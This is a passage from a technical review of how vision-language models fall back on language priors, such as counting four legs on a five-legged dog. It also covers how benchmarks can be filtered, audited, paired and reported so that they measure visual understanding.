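| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 64.00% | 91.67% | 63.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.33% | 81.00% | 41.50% |

GPT-4o's results without images confirm that the unexpected answers can't be guessed. With images, stating the usual fact misled LLaVA-1.5-13B, as intended, but it helped GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact helped the stronger model identify which property the question was about.

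A low score on ViLP doesn't always mean that a model relies on language priors. The benchmark requires one-word answers, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67% mainly because 97% of its replies were longer than one word.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

ViLP's questions push a model towards the usual answer, so their wording may contribute to mistakes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail of familiar things and asked neutral questions about them, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their 91 animals, for instance, are 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.

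They first checked that the five models knew the originals, and all five identified and counted them with 100% accuracy. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) similarly includes original images to check that a model can answer the question when nothing in the image is unusual.

The altered images gave very different results:

| Altered images | Mean of five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% | 9.52% |
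| Car and shoe logos | 6.13% | 9.31% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 14.58% |
| Chess positions with a piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 44.10% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 4.76% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 54.29% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 34.52% |

Average accuracy over the seven types was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from the prior. The average would be 11.4% without the illusions, which raise it because they have yes/no answers and half of them were unaltered. GPT-4.1 answered 92% of the original illusions correctly but only 5% of those altered to reverse the answer.

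For the animal images, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs, which random miscounting would not produce. In the grids, however, the pattern exists only in the image, so a model that fills in the odd cell from its neighbours is not relying on a language prior.

People with limited time to look scored between about 45% and 96%, and could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Vo and colleagues found similar biases in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were released later in 2025.

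### Scenes that are rare but real

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark of 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are unusual but possible, such as a square watermelon. The benchmark uses possible scenes because it is reasonable to doubt a picture of a five-legged dog. The images are photographs from the web, supplemented by generated pictures in several styles.

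Ma and colleagues also dropped the assumption that all models expect the same answer, after finding that models agreed on it less than 80% of the time. Each model first answers every question without the image, which reveals its own prior. Questions it gets right this way are set aside. On the rest, the researchers calculate

prior adherence rate = questions on which the model keeps its blind answer / all remaining questions

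They tested 24 models, including these:

| Model | Prior adherence | Accuracy on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2% | 28.8% |

About 87% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers matched the ones it gave without seeing the image. If it had chosen randomly among the three wrong options for each question, a third would have matched. Ma and colleagues report no human score, but reviewers had to agree that each image clearly supported one answer.

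The paper concludes that larger models do not resist their priors better, but its figures mostly show the opposite. In all six families of open models, the largest had a much lower adherence rate than the smallest. What did persist in larger models was a group of questions on which the image hardly changed their confidence. Ma and colleagues measured this change as

VIG = ln [p_V / (1 − p_V)] − ln [p_B / (1 − p_B)]

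where p_V and p_B are the probabilities of the right answer with and without the image. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A rise from 10% to 80% gives a visual information gain (VIG) of 3.6. Larger models had more questions with a high VIG, but not correspondingly fewer with a low one.

Priors were hardest to overcome in science and mathematics. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what the boy wrote, most leading models answered 114, the correct total.

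### Telling a model which source to use

A model could do well on all these tests by always describing the picture, even when it should use general knowledge. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this mistake and the opposite one, using general knowledge when the model should describe the picture. Their test set, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 questions about unusual images. They gave each model the same image and question twice, once telling it to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. For example, if the image shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert and the question is what surrounds it, the model should answer "desert" under the first instruction and "cityscape" under the second.

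For each instruction, they checked which of the two answers the model considered more likely. A pair counts only if both choices are right, so a model that always follows the same source scores zero, and random choices would score 25%. They also replaced each image with a sentence stating the same unusual fact. These are averages over six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters:

| Source of the unusual fact | Right when told to use it | Right when told to ignore it | Both right |
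|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Sentence | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% |

The models could ignore an image about as well as they could ignore a sentence, but they were much worse at following an image than a sentence. When they made mistakes, they tended to answer from their priors on questions about counts and weights, and from the image on questions about colours and sizes. One model, told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, still answered that watermelon rinds are red.

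Li and colleagues do not report how well people follow the two instructions. Their annotators confirmed only that each question had one answer with the image and another without it.

### Changing the question instead of the image

Singla and colleagues took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and varied the wording of the questions while keeping the images fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions per image. It wrote three of them using the original benchmark question or simpler questions about visual details, and the fourth using only the image, so that no existing text could influence the wording.

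| Model | Original question | Rewritten from the original | Written from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 46.1% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 46.3% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues see the drop as a sign that models rely on the text, but their own blind test is evidence against this. Without images, six open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions, so guessing from the text added little to the original scores. Losing the ability to guess therefore can't explain drops of 27 to 40 points.

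The new questions were harder. Another model rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers also corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied for the new questions.

Another experiment suggests that many failures occurred because the models missed visual details. When models were given simpler questions about the same image and their correct answers, accuracy on the matching type of question rose by about 18 points. Those answers supply some of the information the models would otherwise have to find in the image.

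### Does the model lose the extra leg, or ignore it?

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have failed to encode the extra leg. It may also have encoded the leg but answered from its prior. A third possibility is that it detected the leg but treated the picture as a mistake.

Li and colleagues tested whether the information was lost by trying to reconstruct the image from the model's features. They trained a separate network, using only ordinary photographs, to turn features from the last layer of three small models back into pictures. If the features did not record an extra leg, this network would probably draw the usual number. They then gave it the features of Vo and colleagues' altered animals.

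Two annotators counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of them for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% for each of the other two models. Yet all three models had scored close to zero when asked to count the legs. The results for colour, size and weight were similar, at 92% to 98%. Vo and colleagues reached the same conclusion by showing that a simple classifier could read the leg count from the output of image encoders with 95.26% accuracy.

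So the models rarely lose such obvious features, but they may still lose smaller details. The models Vo and colleagues tested scored 17.57% on shoe logos and 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture.

A network can redraw a dog if it knows where the legs are, even if it doesn't know how many there are, so the redrawn pictures do not prove that the model had counted five legs and then ignored the result. Li and colleagues' results by subject suggest that the distinction between locating and counting matters. When a sentence stated the unusual number, the models got 60.4% of the counting pairs right, compared with 2.8% when they had to count in the image. The paper's main text attributes the errors to a failure to use visual evidence, but its appendix attributes such differences to how easily the model can access the evidence.

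There is more direct evidence of overriding from an experiment that changed the models' internal state. For each model, Li and colleagues learned a single direction u in the list of numbers h that one layer passes on, and replaced the part of h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (u · h) u + c u

One value of c steers the model towards the image and another towards its prior, without any instruction in the prompt. This raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The values of c are the same for every image, so they contain no information about what a particular image shows. When steering made a model switch to the answer in the image, the model must therefore already have had that information. But when the model should follow the image, its share of correct answers rose only from 45.7% to 54.7%, so the prior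 overriding information from the image accounts for only some of the failures.

Removing the background had a larger effect in Vo and colleagues' tests, raising accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cutting the share of expected answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. A familiar setting seems to trigger the prior. But correct answers replaced only about half of the expected answers that disappeared. Other wrong answers replaced the rest, which suggests the models also have trouble counting.

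Some models seem to reject what an image shows. One ViLP picture shows the Eiffel Tower in Beijing, and the question asks which city the tower is in. One model's response mentioned buildings like those around Tiananmen Square but still answered "Paris", on the grounds that the tower exists only there. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini example pictures of animals with extra legs, labelled with the correct counts, and its responses sometimes questioned the labels.

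In WhatIfVis, models failed to follow 54% of the images, but they also failed to follow 26% of the sentences, which state the facts in writing and so leave nothing to misperceive. If models are as reluctant to accept odd facts from images as from sentences, that reluctance could explain up to roughly half of the failures with images.

*VLind-Bench* (2024) tests for other explanations before attributing a wrong answer to a language prior. It checks whether the model has learned the usual fact, whether it recognises the objects in the unusual image, and whether it tends to avoid statements that contradict common sense, as even text-only models can.

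### When following the prior is right

Priors are a form of knowledge, and an image is not always reliable. How much weight each deserves follows from Bayes' rule:

P(five legs | image) / P(four legs | image) = [P(image | five legs) / P(image | four legs)] × [P(five legs) / P(four legs)]

Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs. In a blurred photograph, something that looks like a fifth leg could be a tail or a shadow. If such a photograph is ten times as likely for a five-legged dog as for a four-legged one, the odds are still about 10,000 to 1 in favour of four legs. A sharp photograph that plainly shows five legs might be a million times as likely for a five-legged dog, which would make the odds about 10 to 1 in favour of five.

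The correct answer also depends on whether the question is about the picture. "How many legs does a dog have?" is about dogs in general, so the answer is four whatever the picture shows. The ViLP question about the Eiffel Tower is less clear because the real tower is in Paris, but almost all the people tested understood that such questions were about the picture.

Relying on a prior is an error when the question is about something the image clearly shows and the model gives the usual answer anyway. Most images of altered animals meet these conditions, since people count the legs correctly within seconds. The error matters most when people examine images to find something unusual, as in medical imaging or checking products for defects, two uses that Ma and colleagues mention.

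Models do not always fall back on their priors when they should. Luo and colleagues blurred and pixelated the ViLP images by increasing amounts. Accuracy on the unexpected answers fell rapidly, which is reasonable, but accuracy on the expected answers also fell, to around 50%. GPT-4o did worse on the expected answers with damaged images than with no image.

### Prompts help little, and suppressing priors does harm

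Vo and colleagues told the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image, and accuracy barely improved. Image tools raised o4-mini's score from 23.18% to only 25.08%, partly because it used them on just 30% of the questions. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then declined. Models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36.02%.

Ma and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B. They also tested the trained versions on MMMU-Pro and on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday photographs:

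| Remedy | Prior adherence | Accuracy | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 51.29% | 55.90% | 71.50% |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.60% | 53.01% | – | – |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 47.71% | 43.11% | – | – |
| VCD | 39.15% | 55.48% | – | – |
| Post-hoc penalty | 32.05% | 61.94% | 41.88% | 53.08% |
| NaPO | 37.09% | 57.34% | 49.51% | 66.00% |
| MAPS | 35.09% | 59.01% | 56.84% | 71.68% |

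VCD subtracts the scores the model gives when the image is distorted, much as CF-VQA subtracted the effect of the question. The post-hoc penalty and NaPO train the model to avoid answers that come from its prior. The penalty reduced prior adherence the most, but it lowered scores by 14 points on MMMU-Pro and 18 on RealWorldQA. These drops strongly support the view that priors are useful knowledge.

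MAPS, Ma and colleagues' own method, adds knowledge instead. It finds questions to which the model gives one answer with over 90% probability, then trains the model on sentences describing real exceptions to that answer. On six other models, MAPS reduced prior adherence by 3.4 to 8.1 points and changed general scores by less than one point. The training uses no images, so part of the problem seems to be which answers the model treats as possible. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the training sentences and the benchmark scenarios. Ma and colleagues kept the two sets separate, but the sets may describe similar exceptions.

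Luo and colleagues trained models on damaged images. Their method, Image-DPO, takes a question with its right answer a and a good image v, and makes a worse copy ṽ by blurring, pixelating or editing it. The loss is

−log σ( α log [π(a | q, v) / π_ref(a | q, v)] − α log [π(a | q, ṽ) / π_ref(a | q, ṽ)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is an earlier version of it, and α is a constant. Suppose that training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.6 with the good image and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 with the damaged one. With α = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.35.

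The model can also reduce this loss by becoming less confident about damaged images, without getting better at using good ones. The results still suggest some real improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ViLP's unexpected answers rose from 29.67% to 34.17%, and its accuracy on the expected ones rose from 71.33% to 75.00%, so it had not simply learned to avoid the usual answer. It also invented fewer objects when describing images. Cambrian-8B gained more on the unexpected answers, from 8.67% to 20.83%, but it had often failed to answer in one word, so some of its gain may come from following that instruction better. Both models remained far below the human score of 98%.

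Fine-tuning on WhatIfVis had a larger effect. Li and colleagues trained their six models on 1,136 examples about places, times and surroundings, and the share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. The models also improved on colours and sizes, which were not in the training data. They improved less on counting and hardly at all on weight, where answering requires more than recognising a visible feature.

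Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to their questions. On 200 questions from other sources, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the type of question it trained on. That test included some ViLP questions, but the paper gives no separate score for them, so the gain could reflect better general visual skills rather than less reliance on priors.

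## How should a benchmark be built and reported so that it measures vision?

Most of the tests described so far changed the model or the image. Benchmark designers can also change the questions, and the obvious ones to start with are those a model can answer without the image.

### Removing questions that language models can answer

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) built a benchmark called MMStar this way. Its designers pooled 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks. Some questions contained their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others needed only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Eight language models answered every question without the image, and the designers kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these by hand.

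*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) filtered the exam questions of MMMU. Four language models tried each question ten times without the image, and had to answer even if they replied that the image was needed. The researchers dropped a question if at least three of the four models were right in more than half of their tries. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts removed 70 of these, mostly because the question had no clear connection to its image.

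*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times without the image. The filter removed a question if more than 50% of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for a yes/no question. This step alone removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%.

Asadi and colleagues propose a much stricter method, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. When they used it to compare GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on MMMU-Pro, only 428 of the 1,730 questions remained.

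### Lucky guesses can remove most of a benchmark

A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (3/4)³ = 58%

B-Clean would remove more than half of a four-option benchmark through correct guesses alone, even if every question required the image. With ten models, it would remove 94%.

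The same calculation works for the other filters. The fourth column below assumes four options, and assumes that a model repeats its guess each time it gets the same question:

| Filter | Models | Removes a question if | Removed by guessing alone | Removed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 8 | At least three are right | 32% | 48% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4, ten tries each | At least three are right in most tries | 5% | – |
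| MMGist | 5, eight tries each | More than half of all answers are right | 10% | 41% |
| B-Clean | 3 | Any one is right | 58% | 75% |

If the models made a new guess on every try, the figures for MMMU-Pro and MMGist would fall below 0.1%. Averaging over repeated tries therefore helps a lot when a model's guesses vary, but not when it always picks the same option. Using more models helps in both cases, as long as the rule requires most of them to be right.

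The three models in the B-Clean comparison scored 47% on average without images. Each would score about that if all three could answer the same 30% of the questions and guessed the rest. B-Clean would then remove about 70% of the benchmark, and more than half of the removed questions would have been answered correctly only by luck.

Other designers have accounted for guessing. *DRScaffold* (2026) flags a question only if two language models answer it correctly, which limits the loss from guessing to 6% when there are four options. *DatBench* (2026) tests each question on 27 models and sets a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. It still finds that models can answer over 70% of the questions in its "General" category without the image.

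MMGist's more lenient filter leaves in questions that some models can answer without the image. If two of its five models always answer a question correctly when blind and the other three always fail, the average is 40% and the question stays. B-Clean removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly in its blind run. Averaging also requires more model answers. MMGist's filter needed 930,000, while B-Clean needed about 5,000 for MMMU-Pro.

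### Scores on a filtered benchmark are hard to interpret

Filtering a benchmark's questions with the same models that are later tested on it artificially lowers their scores. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% before B-Clean filtering and 15.4% after it, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This happened because B-Clean had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had already got wrong without the image, so if the model ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero.

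MMStar shows a similar effect. Without images, all eight models used to filter its questions scored below the 24.6% expected from random choice. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%, though *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* suggests that refusals to answer also lowered such scores.

Asadi and colleagues warn that scores after B-Clean are only relative and cannot be compared with those of models that took no part in the filtering. They report that the ranking of the models changed on two of three benchmarks, but even these relative results can be imprecise. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions. With 428 questions, each score has a margin of error of more than four percentage points.

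Filtering may affect rankings less than scores. Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models on the original 23,250 questions and on the 7,262 that remained after all their filters. The average score dropped by 20.3 points, but the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Among the five models used for filtering, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two.

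A later filter removed questions that twelve models with access to the image answered correctly more than 90% of the time on average. Many of those questions may have tested vision well and been easy, so the drop of 20.3 points does not measure how much the models had relied on text.

Removing easy questions also makes errors in the answer key matter more, since mislabelled questions are among those models get wrong. Human reviewers found wrong answers, ambiguous wording or similar defects in 27.8% of the 695 questions that all twelve models failed. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a review by five models and human experts, which removed 1,569 questions.

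Filters also go out of date. The models that filtered MMMU-Pro were all available in 2024, and GPT-5.1 later answered almost half of the benchmark's four-option questions without the images. Newer models know more, and they may have seen the questions during training because the benchmark is public.

### Training on the test set

Questions that pass a blind test can still follow patterns a model could learn. *NaturalBench* (2024) found that MMStar still had such patterns after its filtering. "Yes" was the right answer three times as often as "no", and "white" and "black" were up to ten times as likely as colours such as purple. The same paper reports that on several other benchmarks, GPT-3.5 trained on half of the questions without images scored far above chance on the other half, and sometimes as well as a vision-language model trained with the images.

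Brown and colleagues developed this idea into an audit called the Test-set Stress-Test, which designers are meant to run before they release a benchmark:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and right answers of four parts, without the images.
3. Have the trained model answer the questions in the fifth part, again without the images.
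4. Start again with the original model and a different part held out, until each part has been held out once.

Every question then has an answer from a model that was not trained on it. The bias score s(x) of a multiple-choice question x is the probability this model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, s(x) measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The benchmark's score on the Stress-Test is the average of s(x) over all questions.

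Comparing the model's scores before and after training on the other test questions separates the two kinds of shortcut. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.3 before training and 0.85 after. It must have learned something useful from the other test questions, so the question allows a statistical shortcut. If the probability was 0.9 both before and after, the model probably learned the answer in pretraining, so the shortcut is knowledge-based.

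Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the language model and got these results:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

(GPT-4o's scores count only its chosen answers, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The gains come from unrounded scores.)

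VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both test spatial understanding, generate their questions from templates. The same wording and objects recur, so a pattern in some of the questions usually holds for the rest. For example, some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are the correct answer in none of the 42 that mention them.

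MMMU's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and the answer to one rarely helps with another. GPT-4o could still answer more than half of the multiple-choice questions without the image, which suggests that it relied mainly on what it learned in pretraining. The language model also had far fewer questions to learn from, 847 in MMMU compared with 5,130 in VSI-Bench.

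The MMMU gain depends on the scoring. It is 5.4 points when measured by how often the model's preferred option was right instead of by probabilities. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeats of the experiment. VSI-Bench often has several questions about one scene, so the model could carry information from one question to another. But when the researchers kept all the questions about a scene in the same part of the data, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

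The audit took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench and 14 minutes for MMMU. A simpler version takes seconds. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on features the designer picks and shows which of them predict the answers. For VSI-Bench's object-size questions, almost all the predictive power came from the average size of each type of object. Dishwashers, for instance, averaged 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. A designer could leave dishwashers out and ask about ceiling lights, which averaged 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

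### Pruning has to do better than random removal

Designers can use the bias scores to prune a benchmark. The automatic method removes a batch of questions with the highest scores, reruns the audit on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no high scores remain. It has to rerun the audit each time because removing questions changes the answer frequencies and can create new patterns.

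A drop in the blind score after pruning is not surprising, since pruning targets questions that a model can answer blind. A better test is whether the vision-blind gap grows, and whether it grows more than it would if the same number of questions disappeared at random. Brown and colleagues made this comparison with a video model that they had trained on 10,000 questions similar to VSI-Bench's:

| Method of pruning VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Gap after pruning | Gap after random removal |
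|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Filters written by hand for each question type | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1–14.7 | 12.2–12.4 |
| Automatic, across question types | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

The hand-written filters did best, lowering the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. On the original benchmark, training the model on the 10,000 questions had added 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement did not require vision. On the version pruned with these filters, the same training added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without.

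The gap grew by more than four points for only two of the seven models tested, those with the highest original blind scores, and it shrank slightly for one model. Automatic pruning of MMMU changed the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range produced by random removal (4.6 to 8.8). This fits the finding that MMMU has few patterns to learn, although the same model's gap also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench.

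Pruning can also change what a benchmark measures. The hand-written filters removed 86% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. For this reason, Brown and colleagues released the pruned version as a separate benchmark. There is also no single correct set of questions to remove. Of the 1,132 questions that the language model or the random forest chose for removal, only 68 were chosen by both.

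A small gain in the audit doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger language model might find more. An audit of the text also misses shortcuts that depend on the image, such as the link between rackets and "tennis". *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found shortcuts in both text and images in benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions. On MM-UPD, a small classifier that saw only the text predicted with 90% accuracy whether a question was answerable. On TUBench, the text was less revealing, but a classifier that saw only the image reached over 99% on questions about tables, because the unanswerable ones had been made by blanking out cells.

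For their own benchmark, He and Chen cut 30,386 questions to 8,357 by removing those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. Only 926 of the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions then passed a check against the images. After both steps, the text-only classifier did no better than chance.

### Giving credit only when both images are right

Filtering and pruning start from existing questions and remove the bad ones. A designer can also arrange the questions so that blind answers earn nothing. VQA v2 also used paired images, but a blind model could still get one answer of each pair right. *NaturalBench* closes this gap by scoring the answers together, as Zhang and colleagues had done for clipart scenes. Each item in NaturalBench has two photographs and two questions, for example:

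| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog on the sofa? | Yes | No |
| Is the cat on the sofa? | No | Yes |

Question accuracy gives a point only if a model answers a question correctly for both photographs. Image accuracy requires both questions about a photograph to be right, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. Two kinds of guesser would score as follows:

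| Guesser | Single answers | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random each time | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Gives a question the same answer for both photographs | 50% | 0% | Up to 50% | 0% |

A model that relies on the text belongs in the second row. Image accuracy is less effective at detecting such a model than question accuracy or group accuracy. A model that always answers "yes" about the dog and "no" about the cat, without looking at either photograph, gets both answers right for photograph A and both wrong for photograph B. Its image accuracy is 50%, but its question accuracy and group accuracy are zero.

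The design also kept GPT-3.5 from learning to answer without the images. After training on half of NaturalBench without them, the model still did no better than chance on the other half.

People scored above 90%, while the best models of 2024, including GPT-4o, trailed them by more than 50 points. Part of this gap comes from the strict scoring, which counts a group as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that gets 80% of individual answers right, with independent errors, would get all four right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Group accuracy is therefore not comparable with ordinary accuracy on another benchmark, and reporting both is best.

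Finding paired photographs used to take a lot of work because people had to search by hand. NaturalBench instead looked for pairs in which CLIP or BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, mismatched the captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions with opposite answers from the captions, and two people checked each question. About 800 of the first 2,000 pairs were unusable because one caption fitted both photographs.

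This way of finding pairs could make the benchmark unusually hard for current models, since many use CLIP to encode images. Pairing also requires more questions, because four answers count as only one result for group accuracy. Pairing cannot show that a model used the right part of the image, either. If photograph B were darker than photograph A, a model could learn to answer based on brightness.

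### Lettered options or open answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the options let models gain points by guessing and can contain clues. Yue and colleagues increased the number of options in MMMU-Pro from four to ten. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.0%, and the expected accuracy of random guessing fell from 24.9% to 12.8%.

How much of the drop is due to fewer lucky guesses? If GPT-4o knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then with four options

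k = (64.7 − 24.9) / (100 − 24.9) = 53%

With ten options, such a model would score 53 + 47 × 0.128 = 59%. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain five to six of the 10.7 points. The rest probably came from wrong options that were more tempting than the original three.

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, checked the answer options of a benchmark about Polish language and culture by giving models the image and the options but not the question. If the models picked the right option more than about 60% of the time, the researchers reviewed the question. They could write more plausible wrong options, add more of them, or make the question open-ended. This check finds questions where only one option fits the picture, which a test without the image would miss.

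They also guarded against models that tend to pick a particular letter. A model answers each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its options, so with four options the right answer appears once each as A, B, C and D. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. This multiplies the number of runs by the number of options, which averaged 4.3.

Rotating the answer options doesn't protect against language priors. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time passes a four-option question (1/4)⁴ = 0.4% of the time. But a model that picks "yellow" for every banana will pick it in every rotation, and gets full credit whenever the banana is yellow. For a model that guesses consistently, the relevant chance level is still 25%.

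Turning a numerical question into a multiple-choice one can create a new shortcut. Suppose the right answer is 6 and the designer adds 4, 5, 7 and 8 as the wrong options. If every question follows this pattern, a model can score 100% by choosing the middle value. Shuffling the options doesn't help, since the model can still easily find the middle value. The wrong options have to be sometimes all above the right answer, sometimes all below it, and sometimes on both sides.

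Another approach is to put the text in the image. The vision-only version of MMMU-Pro presents the question and options in a screenshot or photograph, with no separate text. GPT-4o's score dropped from 54.0% to 49.7%, and that of LLaVA-OneVision-72B from 38.0% to 24.0%. A model without the image can no longer answer because it can't read the question. But a model that reads the question from the image can use the same shortcuts as before, so this version tests reading more than it prevents guessing.

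Open questions have no options to choose from, and blind scores on them are often much lower. GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% on one set without the images, although the prompt also discouraged guessing. A model can still guess a common answer to an open question, such as "2" for VSI-Bench's counting questions.

Scoring is the main difficulty with open answers. Yuan and colleagues found questions on which a scoring program could reject a good answer because it used a synonym, an equivalent formula or different rounding. A language model can judge the answers instead, but it also makes mistakes. Scoring rules can also change what the benchmark measures. Kołos and colleagues required correct Polish spelling, so they rejected "Powstanie Warszawskie" (the Warsaw Uprising) because of its capital letters. That rule makes sense in a test of Polish, but a model that breaks it may still have understood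 the picture.

### What to report with a score

None of these methods makes a single accuracy figure sufficient. The following results, reported together, would show much more about whether a model used the images:

| Result | Extra cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Blind score | One more run, without images | Patterns that a model could still learn from the questions |
| Chance level | A short calculation | How often the model really guessed |
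| Vision-blind gap | None after the blind run | Which part of the image the model used |
| In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores of the same model | New images and answers | Shortcuts that work on both sets |
| Score on a private test set | Running the tests for others and replacing questions that leak | Patterns that the private questions share with the public ones |

The blind score depends on whether the prompt says that the image is missing, so it is best to report scores for both prompts and explain how refusals were counted. Some models cannot run without an image, so *HumanVQA* (2026) gave them a plain grey one.

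A blind score can also be high because a model saw the test questions during training. To detect this, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* compares a vision-language model with the language model from which its developers built it:

leakage = max(0, blind score − score of the original language model)

The vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and 44.8% with them. Mixtral, the language model it was built on, scored 25.7%, so the leakage by this formula is 17.9 points. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when it was first shown two example questions, which made it less likely to refuse or use the wrong format. That score would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points, and even those could reflect general knowledge that Sphinx-X-MoE gained in its further training.

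Designers should report chance level as both the score from choosing at random and the best score possible from giving the same answer to every question. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, choosing at random scores 24.9% and always choosing the most frequent option scores 27.8%. The difference can be much larger on open questions, where random guessing scores almost nothing but always giving a common answer like "2" can score over 50%.

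The vision-blind gap is more informative when reported for separate groups of questions than for a whole benchmark. Singla and colleagues report it by question type and by model, and on their original questions it ranged from 34 to 61 points. *HumanVQA* reports scores of 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it. It then repeats its analysis for each model using only the questions that model got wrong without the image, which removes the easiest guesses but leaves the benchmark itself unchanged.

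A gap can also be small because the model can answer most of the questions without the images. On ViLP, GPT-4o's gap was about −1 point for images that showed the expected answer and 66 points for images that showed an unexpected one. A reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model ignored the images.

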